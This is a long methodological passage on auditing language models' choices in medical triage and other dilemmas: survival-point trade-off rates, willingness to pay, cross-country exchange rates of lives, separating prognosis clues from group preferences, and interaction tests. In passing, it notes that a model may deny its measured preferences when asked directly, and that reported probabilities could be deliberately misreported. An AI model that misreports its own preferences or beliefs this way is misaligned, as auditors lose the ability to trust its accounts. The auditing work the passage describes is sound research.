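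So 1,000 dilemmas are enough to show that the model favours group B, but not to show whether the label is worth 2 survival points or 10.

### When the ratio misleads

The ratio becomes unstable when the survival coefficient is close to zero. Suppose another model has a survival coefficient of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.002, and a group coefficient of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.09. The ratio is 100 points, and the delta method gives an interval from −43 to 243. The interval includes zero even though the group coefficient is more than three standard errors from zero.

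Fieller's method gives a more accurate answer, which consists of every rate above 30 and every rate below −312. It includes negative rates because the true survival coefficient could be slightly below zero. If survival counts in a patient's favour at all, the label offsets at least 30 points, with no upper limit from the data. A report should therefore give the rate as "30 points or more" alongside both coefficients.

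A single rate can also obscure a curved response to survival. Suppose a model's score rises by 2.0 when survival goes from 20% to 40%, by 0.7 from 40% to 60%, and by 0.3 from 60% to 80%. The average is still 0.05 per point, but the group label now offsets 3 points among the sickest patients, about 9 in the middle range, and 20 among those most likely to survive, so a rate of 6 isn't accurate for any of them. Rates for age have the same problem. Gandhi and Balas's model penalised only the 90-year-olds, so a rate per decade would spread the penalty over decades in which there was almost none.

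Some models never trade one attribute for another. The earlier model, for example, follows a lexical ordering, using the group label only to break ties in survival chance. The label can't offset even the smallest survival gap, so the true rate is zero, but there are no finite logit coefficients to divide. Dividing the AMCEs instead gives a wrong answer of 10 survival points, because going from 20% to 80% survival has an AMCE of 75 percentage points, or 1.25 per point of survival, and group B's AMCE is 12.5.

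Even when a model trades survival against group, perfectly consistent choices may not reveal the rate. If a model consistently chose by survival and group alone, any rate between 0 and 20 points would produce the same answers in the bed experiment, because the smallest survival gap is 20 points. The researcher would need pairs with gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points to narrow the range.

### What a language model would pay for a hotel room

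Economists estimate willingness to pay for an attribute by dividing its coefficient by the price coefficient. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated it for language models that book hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 dilemmas offered two rooms in Hong Kong with different combinations of view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price.

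Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied that access to the hotel club was worth HK$1,874 a night, compared with HK$1,349 for GPT-4o, HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and HK$437 for human guests in an earlier study. Gemini's figure was lower than Llama's even though its coefficient for club access was five times as large (9.94 against 1.94), because its price coefficient was about eleven times as large. Comparing only the coefficients for club access would have ranked Gemini above Llama.

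The rates also depended on the wording. Llama's willingness to pay for the club fell by more than half, to HK$864, when the prompt no longer mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails. A triage vignette that describes a patient's children at length could inflate the weight of dependents in the same way.

Changing the description of the user could make the ratio meaningless. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the club rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Price probably had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, so the ratio's denominator was close to zero. When the researchers added three examples of the traveller choosing the more expensive room, the price coefficient changed sign and every estimate of willingness to pay became negative. For a student on a tight budget,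 Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers couldn't fit the equation.

### Waiting times against opening hours

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea to hospital management. In the study, two Qwen3.5 models chose between ways of running an emergency department. The options came from an earlier simulation and differed in average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a unit for minor injuries. Shorter waits always required longer opening hours. Each model answered as a patient, a physician and an operations manager.

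The researchers fitted a logistic regression with one coefficient for waiting time, one for opening hours and one for position. They expressed the trade-off as a share:

λ = waiting coefficient / (waiting coefficient + hours coefficient)

Neither coefficient was allowed to be negative, so λ lies between 0 (only opening hours count) and 1 (only waiting time counts). Unlike a simple ratio, it can't become enormous. It can still be converted into a trade-off rate using the coefficients' step sizes, which are 15 minutes of waiting and 63 opening hours a week. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, had a λ of 0.64 in the operations role, so one minute less waiting counted as much as about 7.6 extra opening hours a week.

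The confidence intervals come from a parametric bootstrap, which simulated 1,000 new sets of answers from the fitted probabilities and estimated λ again for each set. In the operations role, the larger model's interval ran from 0.58 to 0.80, or roughly 6 to 17 hours per minute. Of the six combinations of model and role, only this one had an interval that excluded both 0 and 1. For the smaller model as patient or physician, the interval ran all the way from 0 to 1, so the trade-off could barely be estimated from the choices. On pairs held back from the fitting, the order of the options predicted the smaller model's choices as accurately as the full equation did. The bootstrap also assumes that the fitted equation is correct, so even these wide intervals may be too narrow.

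The uncertainty could change which schedule a hospital would choose. Two of the schedules differ by 8 opening hours a week and almost exactly one minute of waiting. The longer hours are worthwhile only if a minute is worth more than about 8.1 hours. A minute is worth 7.6 hours under the fitted weight, which favours the shorter hours, but 8.2 under the average of the bootstrap weights, which favours the longer ones.

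### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known trade-off rates for language models come from much more abstract questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two short statements and asked which state of the world they would prefer. In one experiment, the statements described different numbers of people from different countries being saved from a terminal illness.

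The researchers asked each question several times in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles a logit model but has normally distributed errors and gives every outcome its own average utility and its own variance. Next, they fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives saved, and a and b differ between countries. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives that have equal utility. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

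The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to the slope. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.30, the rate is 1.35 if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.13. A modest preference between countries can turn into a large exchange rate when the number of lives has little influence on the choice. A survival coefficient near zero causes the same problem, but the exponential makes it worse here.

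Critics objected that the prompt didn't say what would happen to the people in the other option, so a model could have been choosing which piece of news it would rather hear. In a rerun of the published code, each option also stated that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, but the direction of the preference stayed the same. The researchers replied that they had meant to compare states of the world against a baseline, so the new wording asked about different states. They added that the rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering.

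Mazeika and colleagues had tested other rewordings and found that the utilities correlated strongly across them. But a correlation mostly reflects whether outcomes keep their relative positions, so it can stay high even when the exchange rates change several-fold.

Arctotherium later used a similar method on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and found only one that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex, so unequal rates are not peculiar to GPT-4o. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which the model is deployed. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compared the compensation that models assign to a one-hour delay in different countries. The results differed between models, and some models were much more sensitive to wording than others.

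The Center for AI Safety has also published data on GPT-5.5 and other models in files named "exchange rates". These files rank individual people by Elo scores computed from pairwise choices. The difference between two people's scores gives the odds that a model prefers one to the other, but not how much of anything else would offset that preference.

The ten-to-one rate from the abstract comparisons is poor evidence of how GPT-4o would choose between patients in triage. Taken literally, it would make an American with a 60% chance of survival count for as much as a Japanese patient with a 6% chance, so GPT-4o would give the last bed to a Japanese patient with a 7% chance. The comparisons varied how many people were saved, never one person's chance of survival. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200, which reveals little about how a model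 weighs a 40% chance against a 60% one. A triage vignette also describes both patients' conditions and makes clear that the one who doesn't get the bed will die, much like the wording that reduced the rate to 1.7. To measure how many survival points a nationality is worth in triage, a researcher would have to add nationality to the bed experiment as an attribute and divide its coefficient by the one for survival.

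## Telling a criterion from a bias or a guess about prognosis

In the invented model for the bed experiment, being ten years younger is worth 4 survival points and being in group B is worth 6. Whether a hospital should object to either effect depends partly on its ethical principles and partly on why the attribute affects the choice. A model might favour a younger patient because that patient has lived fewer years, or because it predicts a higher chance of survival than the vignette states.

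### Sorting attributes under principles

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, grouped eight principles under four aims. A lottery and first come, first served both aim to treat people equally. Putting the sickest or the youngest first favours the worst off. Saving the most lives or the most years of life maximises benefit. The remaining two principles concern social usefulness. *Instrumental value* gives priority to people who will help save others, such as workers making a vaccine in a pandemic, and reciprocity rewards past contributions, such as donating an organ. (Reciprocity could also count against patients whose habits made them ill, though Hosseini and colleagues found that language models recognise such responsibility and still refuse to allocate by it.)

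The table applies the main principles to the bed experiment, with social disadvantage added. "Clue only" means the attribute matters only for what it suggests about survival or remaining years.

| Principle | Survival chance | Age | Dependents | Disadvantage | Race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the most lives | Higher first | Clue only | No | Clue only | Clue only |
| Save the most life-years | Higher first | Younger first | No | Clue only | Clue only |
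| Youngest first | No | Younger first | No | No | No |
| Help those worst off over a whole life | No | Younger first | No | Disadvantaged first | Disputed |
| Instrumental value | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Lottery | No | No | No | No | No |

After survival chance, age has the strongest case for being a legitimate criterion. On the *fair innings* view, everyone should have the chance to live a normal span, so a 30-year-old has a stronger claim than a 70-year-old. Persad and colleagues add that everyone passes through different ages, so priority for the young is unlike priority by race or sex. Their proposal, the complete lives system, takes prognosis into account and gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40, with less for infants and the old. The bed experiment couldn't distinguish this age pattern from a simple youngest-first rule, because its youngest patients are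 30.

The argument for considering dependents is that saving a parent also helps the children. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle considered dependents when they allocated scarce dialysis machines. Persad and colleagues call this inappropriate and warn against building conventional ideas of a valuable life into allocation. They would count instrumental value mainly in public health emergencies, for people who help save others.

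Disadvantage can count toward priority if "worst off" refers to a person's whole life. Persad and colleagues apply that idea to years lived, and argue that priority for the young has an appeal that priority for women, poor people or minorities lacks. None of their eight principles treats race as a reason for priority, but race can affect a calculation of life-years. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) estimated patients' remaining years from American life tables that differ by age, sex and race. A model that used such tables to maximise life-years could rank two otherwise identical patients by race.

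### Where the principles disagree

Saving the most lives favours the 70-year-old man from group A, who has a 60% chance of survival, over the 30-year-old woman from group B, who has two dependents and a 40% chance. If survivors of their ages live another 15 and 50 years respectively, the bed would give him 9 expected years or her 20, so saving the most life-years favours her, as does treating the youngest first.

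Over many dilemmas, each principle produces a different pattern of choices. If a model only tries to save the most lives and accepts the stated chances, every coefficient except the one for survival should be about zero. The advantage of youth is the same at every chance of survival under youngest first, but grows with that chance under life-years, because the 35 extra years amount to 7 expected years at a 20% chance and 28 at an 80% chance.

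The bed experiment can't test sickest first, because both patients will die without the bed. To test it, a researcher would have to include each patient's chance of surviving without the bed. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) gives an example in which a ventilator would double either patient's chance of survival, from 20% to 40% for one and from 40% to 80% for the other. Giving it to the stronger patient adds 40 percentage points instead of 20, so it saves more lives on average. Giving it to the weaker patient leaves both with a 40% chance, which is better for whoever is worst off.

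Triage guidance resolves this conflict differently in a crisis. Emergency rooms normally treat the sickest first, but New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines, which Echenique and colleagues quote, make saving the most lives the primary goal in an influenza pandemic. Italian guidance from 2020 also considers life expectancy, and therefore age. Ethicists still disagree. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first because it ignores how much treatment would help and who will become sick later. Kerstein and Bognar support it and would also count quality of life, according to the reply by Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), *Standing By Our Principles*.

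The principles conflict less often among real patients than in a conjoint experiment. Herington and colleagues simulated ventilator shortages using 3,707 hospital admissions from New York State. With one ventilator for every two patients, ranking by age saved about 29 more lives and 3,408 more life-years per thousand patients than a lottery. New York's protocol, which ranks patients by an organ-failure score in order to save lives, saved only 13 more lives and 416 more life-years than a lottery. The score put 86% of patients in its best band, so a lottery decided most cases.

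### A label as a clue to prognosis

A model that gives weight to age might therefore be using it to estimate which choice would save the most lives. Economists similarly distinguish statistical discrimination, which uses a group as evidence about something else, from a preference for or against the group itself. The patient who loses the bed is no better off either way, but the remedies differ, because better clinical information might correct a mistaken estimate of survival but would not change a preference.

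*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes a gender gap that diagnosis may explain. Three models received the same account of two weeks of headache, blurred vision and nausea, with only the patient's age and gender changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 97% of the 25-year-old men to the emergency room but only 7% of the 25-year-old women. It sent all the 65-year-olds. The models often diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that is much more common in women of childbearing age. For men they more often raised the possibility of a tumour or other mass. Wong argues that both diagnoses need urgent investigation, so gender was a real clue to the diagnosis, but the models were wrong to infer that the women needed less urgent care.

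The evidence is limited to one set of symptoms and 30 answers per condition, and the diagnosis doesn't fully explain Claude's triage choices. Claude also mentioned the same diagnosis for every 25-year-old man. It gave 87% of 38-year-old women that diagnosis but still sent them all to the emergency room.

Models sometimes give this kind of reason themselves. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), GPT-4o put a cisgender woman first in a queue for gynaecology and explained that she was more likely to need the service. For mental health care it put a transgender man first, explaining that discrimination might have worsened his condition. Such explanations are weak evidence of what drove a choice. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked four models how they weighed different diagnostic errors. The reported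 weights correctly predicted only 24% to 60% of the models' decisions, compared with 61% to 82% for weights estimated from the decisions. The estimated weights had an advantage because they were fitted to those decisions, but the reported weights still predicted poorly.

In the bed experiment, the two explanations combine into one coefficient:

group coefficient = v + s × d

Here v is the value the model places on group B itself, s is the weight it gives each point of its own estimate of survival chance, and d is how many points higher it estimates a group B patient's chance to be when the vignette states the same figure for both groups. With s at 0.05, a group coefficient of 0.30 could mean that v is 0.30 and d is zero, or that v is zero and d is 6. It could also mean that v is −0.10 and d is 8, so that the model gives patients in group B lower priority for their group itself but estimates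 their chance of survival to be much higher than stated.

The age effect has the same ambiguity. Being 70 instead of 30 counts against a patient as much as a 16-point drop in the stated chance of survival. Among Herington and colleagues' patients, 90% of those aged 25 to 34 survived, compared with 69% of those aged 65 to 74. A model that adjusted the stated chances by three-quarters of this 21-point gap would produce the whole age effect without valuing younger lives more. Race, by contrast, didn't significantly predict survival once Herington and colleagues adjusted for age and illness, so their data give little support for using it as a clue to prognosis, although they couldn't rule out small differences.

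### Stating the prognosis

The simplest test compares dilemmas that state each patient's chance of survival with dilemmas that give only a diagnosis. Suppose the group coefficient is 0.50 without the stated chances and 0.30 with them. The 0.20 difference probably comes from the model using the group label as a clue to the patient's chance of survival.

The remaining 0.30 might still not be a preference. The model may not fully accept the stated figure, or the label may be a clue to something the figure leaves out. For example, a patient's chance of leaving hospital alive doesn't show how many years they will live afterwards. This matters most for age. Gandhi and Balas told their model that prognosis and expected benefit were equal, and it still penalised 90-year-olds. That might reflect fair innings, a bias against treating the very old, or an assumption about remaining years that persisted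 despite the instruction. Stating the expected years as well would rule out the last explanation, if the model accepted the figure.

Even the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 is hard to interpret, because putting a probability in the prompt can change how a model weighs outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave models four diagnostic tasks in which they could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. The models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate and so added no information. An allocation dilemma has no option to defer, so the shift might be smaller there. A safer comparison would include a number in both versions of the prompt. One could give the average survival rate for everyone admitted to the unit, and the other each patient's own chance of survival.

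### Varying the precision

A researcher can also keep the stated chance the same but vary how reliable it sounds, attributing it either to a prediction model tested on thousands of similar patients or to a doctor's quick guess. If the language model uses the label as a clue to prognosis, the label should affect its choices more when the stated chance sounds less reliable.

Suppose that a model combines the stated chance with its own guess from the label, and gives each a weight according to its precision. If the two errors are independent, the weight on the stated chance is:

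w = (error of the guess)² / [(error of the guess)² + (error of the stated chance)²]

Both errors are standard deviations. If the guess has an error of 15 points and is 12 points higher for group B, the label raises the believed chance by (1 − w) × 12 points. Each point adds 0.05 to the score. The last column shows a model that simply favors group B.

| Error of the stated chance | Weight on the stated chance | Group coefficient if the label is a clue | Group coefficient if the model values the group |
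| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 15 points | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30 points | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With an error of 15 points, the two models have the same group coefficient, and only the other rows separate them.

The survival-point rate from the previous section would be misleading here, because a less reliable survival figure lowers the survival coefficient and so raises the rate for group B even if the model's preference for the group stays the same. Comparing the group coefficient with that of an attribute that gives little information about survival, such as dependents, is a better way to allow for changes in the model's consistency between wordings.

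A constant group coefficient is weak evidence if the model didn't respond to the wording. The survival coefficient provides a check, since it should fall as the stated chance becomes less reliable. A rising group coefficient isn't conclusive either, because a model might use social details as tiebreakers when the medical facts are uncertain, without treating them as predictors of survival.

### Separating probabilities from priorities

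The most direct approach is to elicit the model's beliefs. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They tested six models, each at three reasoning settings, on 1,248 versions of the cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had written to test ChatGPT Health. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

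A model that minimises expected cost should refer a patient when the expected cost of not referring is higher:

p × cost of a missed emergency > (1 − p) × cost of a needless referral

Here p is the model's probability that the case is an emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The researchers fitted a logistic regression of the model's decisions on its probabilities, found the threshold that best explained the decisions, and used it to calculate how heavily the model weighs a missed emergency relative to a needless referral.

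Without instructions, the models' cost ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and changed with the reasoning setting. Generally, 80% to 100% of decisions followed the rule implied by the model's own probabilities and a single cost ratio. When the prompt specified a ratio, capable GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely. The Claude models moved toward it but not as far, and small models without reasoning hardly moved.

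This helps explain a failure that looked like poor medical knowledge. ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the clear emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at ranking patients by their need for emergency care. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without more needless referrals. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been that the model wasn't told how to weigh the two errors. But ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals, and the researchers could no longer test the original service.

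A recovered ratio is only as meaningful as the probabilities used to calculate it, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. If a model refers patients when it reports a probability of emergency above 30%, its implied ratio is 70 to 30, or about 2.3. But if only 10% of patients at that threshold need emergency care, the ratio in practice is 90 to 10, or 9.

The method could already help separate clues from preferences in single-patient triage, because the cases varied race and sex and the data are public. A researcher could fit a separate cost ratio for each group. If the reported probabilities differed between groups, that would suggest that the model uses race or sex as a clue, while a difference in cost ratios would mean that it requires stronger evidence of an emergency for one group than for the other.

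### From one patient to two

Choosing between two patients involves two probabilities and no needless referral, since both need the bed. Multiplying each patient's survival chance by the value the model places on saving that patient gives a comparable rule. The model picks the group B patient when:

B's chance × value of saving B > A's chance × value of saving A

If a language model is indifferent between a group B patient with a 54% chance of survival and a group A patient with a 60% chance, its choices give saving the group B patient 60/54, or 1.11, times the weight. At that ratio, a group A patient with a 20% chance is matched by a group B patient with an 18% chance, a gap of only 2 points. The paired logit model implies a 6-point gap in both cases. Dilemmas with close survival chances, some high and some low, would show whether a constant ratio or a constant gap fits better.

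The cost-ratio logic has limits here. It assumes that the model's choices depend only on outcomes and their value, so it can't represent a preference for a lottery. Doctors' judgments can show whether a referral was needed in emergency triage, but they can't settle who should get the bed, because that depends on the allocation principle.

### Adding the model's estimates to the regression

For a triage audit, the researcher would describe each patient in a separate conversation and ask the model for the patient's chance of survival with the bed. If the description states a 60% chance, the model will probably just repeat it, so this test needs vignettes with clinical details and no stated chance. The difference between the model's estimates for the two patients then replaces the stated survival difference in the paired logit model.

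Suppose the group coefficient in these vignettes is 0.30 when the regression includes the clinical details but not the model's estimates. If the estimates are 4 points higher for group B for the same clinical details, and each point adds 0.05, the model's beliefs account for 0.20 of the coefficient. Adding the estimates to the regression should lower the group coefficient to 0.10.

That 0.10 could still reflect beliefs that the model didn't report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reported probabilities contain everything a model's decisions reveal about a patient. If they do, knowing the decision shouldn't help predict the true diagnosis once the probability is known. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, reducing the prediction error by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for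 Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' reported probabilities are therefore useful but incomplete controls. The test also can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

Random error in the estimates has a similar effect. If a fifth of the variation in the estimates within each group is noise, the coefficient on the estimates falls from 0.05 to about 0.04, and the group coefficient rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. Averaging several estimates for each patient reduces this error.

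A model can treat a group unfairly even when the group coefficient is zero. It might underestimate group A patients' chances of survival for no good reason, then choose consistently based on those estimates. Controlling for the estimates would make the group effect disappear from the regression, but group A patients would still lose beds because of their label. An audit should report the group coefficient both with and without the estimates as a control, and compare the estimates with real survival rates where such data exist.

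### Whether every group effect is a fault

Gandhi and Balas use *counterfactual invariance* as their benchmark, meaning that changing a social label should not change the decision if need, prognosis and benefit are equal. The Manhattan Institute calls the broader idea individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike whatever their group. The case for it is strong in triage, because each patient has one life to lose and a label is a crude measure of what that person has been through. A White patient who grew up in poverty might lose the bed to a wealthy patient from a disadvantaged group, and so suffer for an injustice they did not cause.

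Supporters of group fairness reply that treating everyone alike can preserve earlier injustice. If poverty or poor access to care has made a patient sicker, ranking by survival chance penalises that patient again. On this view, some priority for disadvantaged patients could be a legitimate criterion, much as priority for the young is under the fair innings argument. This reasoning would support priority based on a measure of disadvantage better than priority based on race. GPT-5's choices in Gandhi and Balas's audit don't follow such a policy consistently, since unemployment counted against a patient.

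Gandhi and Balas accept that other ethical frameworks might interpret some of their results differently. They also object that the model applies these weights implicitly and without explanation. Persad and colleagues require an allocation system to be understandable and open to public discussion and revision. A hidden priority for the disadvantaged fails that requirement, even if the same priority could be defended when stated openly.

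The Manhattan Institute recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the model while monitoring outcomes by group. Hiding a label can leave other clues, such as names. When the researcher deleted the gender field but left the names, models still chose women in 54.1% of the favourable scenarios, down from 56.4%. Monitoring outcomes alone can't show whether group membership affected the choices. In Herington and colleagues' simulation, a rule that ranked patients by age and ignored race gave ventilators to 60% of Black patients and 47% of White patients, because the Black patients were younger on average.

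Hiding all social information would also prevent a hospital from applying a priority it had openly chosen. It might, for example, decide to give patients from the poorest neighbourhoods an advantage worth 3 survival points. If the experiment includes both neighbourhood and race, the regression can show whether the model gives these patients 3 points or 10, and whether race still affects the choice between patients from equally poor neighbourhoods.

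## Interactions and rigid priority orders

A language model might favour one race only when two patients come from equally poor neighbourhoods, or only when both are women. A regression that gives each attribute a single effect averages over such differences. To find them, researchers add *interaction terms*, usually by multiplying two attributes and giving the product its own coefficient. If that coefficient is zero, each attribute has the same effect at every level of the other.

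### When patients are clinically close

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the invented model uses the group label only when two patients have similar chances of survival. The table shows how often the model chooses a patient over another in group A who differs only in survival chance, ignoring position.

| Patient's chance of survival | Wins if in group A | Wins if in group B | Gain, in percentage points |
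| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the competitor's | 50.0% | 57.4% | +7.4 |
| 20 points lower | 26.9% | 33.2% | +6.3 |
| 40 points lower | 11.9% | 15.4% | +3.5 |
| 60 points lower | 4.7% | 6.3% | +1.6 |

The gain almost disappears at 60 points, even though the model has no interaction term. The label adds 0.30 to the score in every row, but that changes fewer outcomes when survival almost determines the choice. The relative effect grows, from a 15% better chance of getting the bed in the first row to a 33% better chance in the last.

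Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on the scale. A linear regression on wins and losses would show one here, but the paired logit model would not. Percentage points show how many patients the label affects, which is what matters to patients. Log odds are better for judging whether the language model gives the label less weight when the medical facts are clear. In the dizziness audit, labels mattered less when cases contained clearer diagnostic information. This may partly reflect the difference between scales, since clear information pushes recommendation rates towards 0 or 100%.

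To test whether the label's weight depends on the survival gap, a researcher can add the product of the group difference and the gap to the regression. If the product's coefficient were −0.005, the label's weight would be 0.30 between patients with equal chances, 0.20 at a gap of 20 points, 0.10 at 40 and zero at 60. The product assumes that the weight changes linearly with the gap. Estimating a separate group coefficient for each of the four gaps avoids this assumption, and would also reveal a model that uses the label only to break ties. This needs dilemmas with a wide range of gaps, and *Same Facts, Different Updates* has only two, both small.

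Even on the log-odds scale, an apparent interaction can arise because the logistic curve fits the choices badly. The evidence for an interaction is stronger when an effect changes direction. If a label makes patients more likely to be chosen at one survival gap and less likely at another, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

### Race and gender together

Here are the points that two models add for each combination of group and gender:

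| Patient | Invented model | Another model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A man | 0 | 0 |
| Group A woman | 0 | −0.30 |
| Group B man | +0.30 | 0 |
| Group B woman | +0.30 | +0.30 |

On average, both models add 0.30 for group B and nothing for gender, so a regression without interactions would give almost the same coefficients for both. But in the other model, being in group B helps only women. A woman in group A would be chosen over an otherwise identical man 42.6% of the time, and a woman in group B 57.4% of the time.

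Adding the product of group and gender reveals this, but the coefficient for group B is then easy to mistake for the overall group effect, when it describes only the reference gender. The other model's coefficient is 0 if group A men are the reference and 0.60 if group A women are.

Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, object that the interaction effects themselves also depend on the reference. The conventional interaction for group B women, with group A men as the reference, is:

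interaction = combined effect − effect of group among men − effect of gender in group A

For the other model this is 0.30 − 0 − (−0.30) = 0.60. Any combination that includes a reference level automatically gets zero. Egami and Imai propose the *average marginal interaction effect* (AMIE), which subtracts average effects instead:

AMIE = combined effect − average effect of group − average effect of gender

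They define it for choice probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for scores. The last column below shows each combination's interaction relative to the average of all four.

| Patient | Conventional, reference group A men | Conventional, reference group A women | Average marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A man | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Group A woman | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Group B man | 0 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
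| Group B woman | +0.60 | 0 | +0.15 |

The two conventional analyses use the same choices, but one seems to show a bonus for group B women and the other a penalty for group B men. The differences between the rows of the last column depend on how common each level is, but not on the reference. The AMIE of group B women compared with group A men is zero here, but it would be 0.18 if 80% of patients were men, because the average effect of group would fall from 0.30 to 0.12.

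With two attributes of two levels each, it is clearest to report the group effect separately for men (0) and women (0.60). The AMIE is more useful when there are many combinations and no natural reference, such as the 12 combinations of race and occupation in Gandhi and Balas's audit.

Egami and Imai applied it to an experiment by Elizabeth Carlson in which 547 people from Ugandan villages chose between fictional presidential candidates. Sharing the voter's ethnicity gained a candidate 5.3 percentage points on average. The gain was 10.7 points for members of parliament with a good record and almost zero for those without one. The method also splits the difference between two candidates into parts. When neither had a good record, a businessman of the voter's ethnicity did 2.4 points worse than a member of parliament of another ethnicity. Shared ethnicity added 5.3 points, being a businessman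 subtracted 4.7, and the combination of the two subtracted another 3.0.

### Whether an attribute matters in any way

Gender can affect the other model's choices even if an audit reports an AMCE for gender close to zero, because positive and negative effects may have cancelled out. A narrow confidence interval around zero rules out only a large average effect. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, criticise the inference that an attribute doesn't matter because its AMCE is close to zero, and they find this inference in several published studies.

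Their alternative, the *conditional randomization test*, asks whether an attribute affects the choice in any way, alone or in combination with others. To test gender in the bed experiment, a researcher would fit a flexible model to the choices and add up the squares of the coefficients that involve gender, including its interactions. The researcher would then redraw every patient's gender at random, leave the other attributes and the language model's choices unchanged, and calculate the total again. If gender has no influence, the real genders are just another random draw, so the real total should look like the rest. With 2,000 redraws, the p-value is:

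p = (1 + k) / 2,001

Here k is the number of redrawn totals at least as large as the real one. The p-value relies only on the randomisation, so it is valid even if the flexible model is wrong, though a poor model makes real effects harder to find. An ordinary logistic regression with every two-way interaction can give invalid p-values when it has many coefficients relative to the amount of data.

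Ham and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 1,396 Americans each judged five pairs of immigrants. A test based on the AMCE found no significant difference between immigrants from Mexico and from Europe (p = 0.27), but the new test did (p = 0.042). The largest interactions combined country of origin with education and with earlier trips to the United States, including illegal entry. In a second experiment, the p-value for the gender of congressional candidates was about 0.9 with the AMCE and about 0.03 with the new test. Part of that difference came from emphasising the interaction between gender and party. An ordinary test that included the same interaction gave a p-value of 0.40.

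In simulations with 3,000 choices, the test was only about 3 percentage points less likely than the AMCE test to detect an attribute without interactions, and about 20 points more likely to detect one when interactions accounted for around 30% of the variation. However, it shows only that an attribute matters, not how much or for whom. The flexible model that Ham and colleagues used tends to drop an interaction if neither attribute has an effect on its own, so the test could miss a pure reversal.

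### Combined labels in other dilemmas

Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) tested combinations of labels outside medicine in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, collecting 50,400 responses from nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to decide whom to drive home, rescue from the sea, throw out of a sinking balloon or hit with a car. In some trials the people differed in one attribute, such as race, gender or looks. In others they had combinations of two, covering all 21 pairings of seven attributes.

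Models showed stronger preferences when attributes were combined. For example, the 2025 preprint by Yan, Zhu and Xu reports that models favoured good-looking people much more strongly when a second attribute was present. It suggests that models' leanings can be hidden in simple questions but not in complex ones.

This is weak evidence of an interaction. The researchers averaged each label's frequency over all the combinations that contained it, and didn't estimate whether, for example, the effect of race differed between women and men. The frequencies also have different benchmarks, since a model with no preference would choose each of three races a third of the time but each of nine combinations of race and gender only a ninth of the time. Race and gender are one of the 21 pairings, so a new analysis of the same answers could compare the race effect across genders directly.

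### When one attribute overrides the rest

In an additive score, enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another. *Lexical ordering* doesn't allow this. One attribute decides every case in which it differs, and the others only break ties. There are also rules in between. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) describes one that checks whether an option's largest gain sufficiently offsets its largest loss. Another, the *lexicographic semiorder*, ignores small differences. As *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines it, the chooser picks the left option over the right one when:

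x(left) − x(right) > ε

Here x is the value on the most important attribute and ε is the smallest difference that counts. If the options differ by less than ε on that attribute, the choice depends on the next one.

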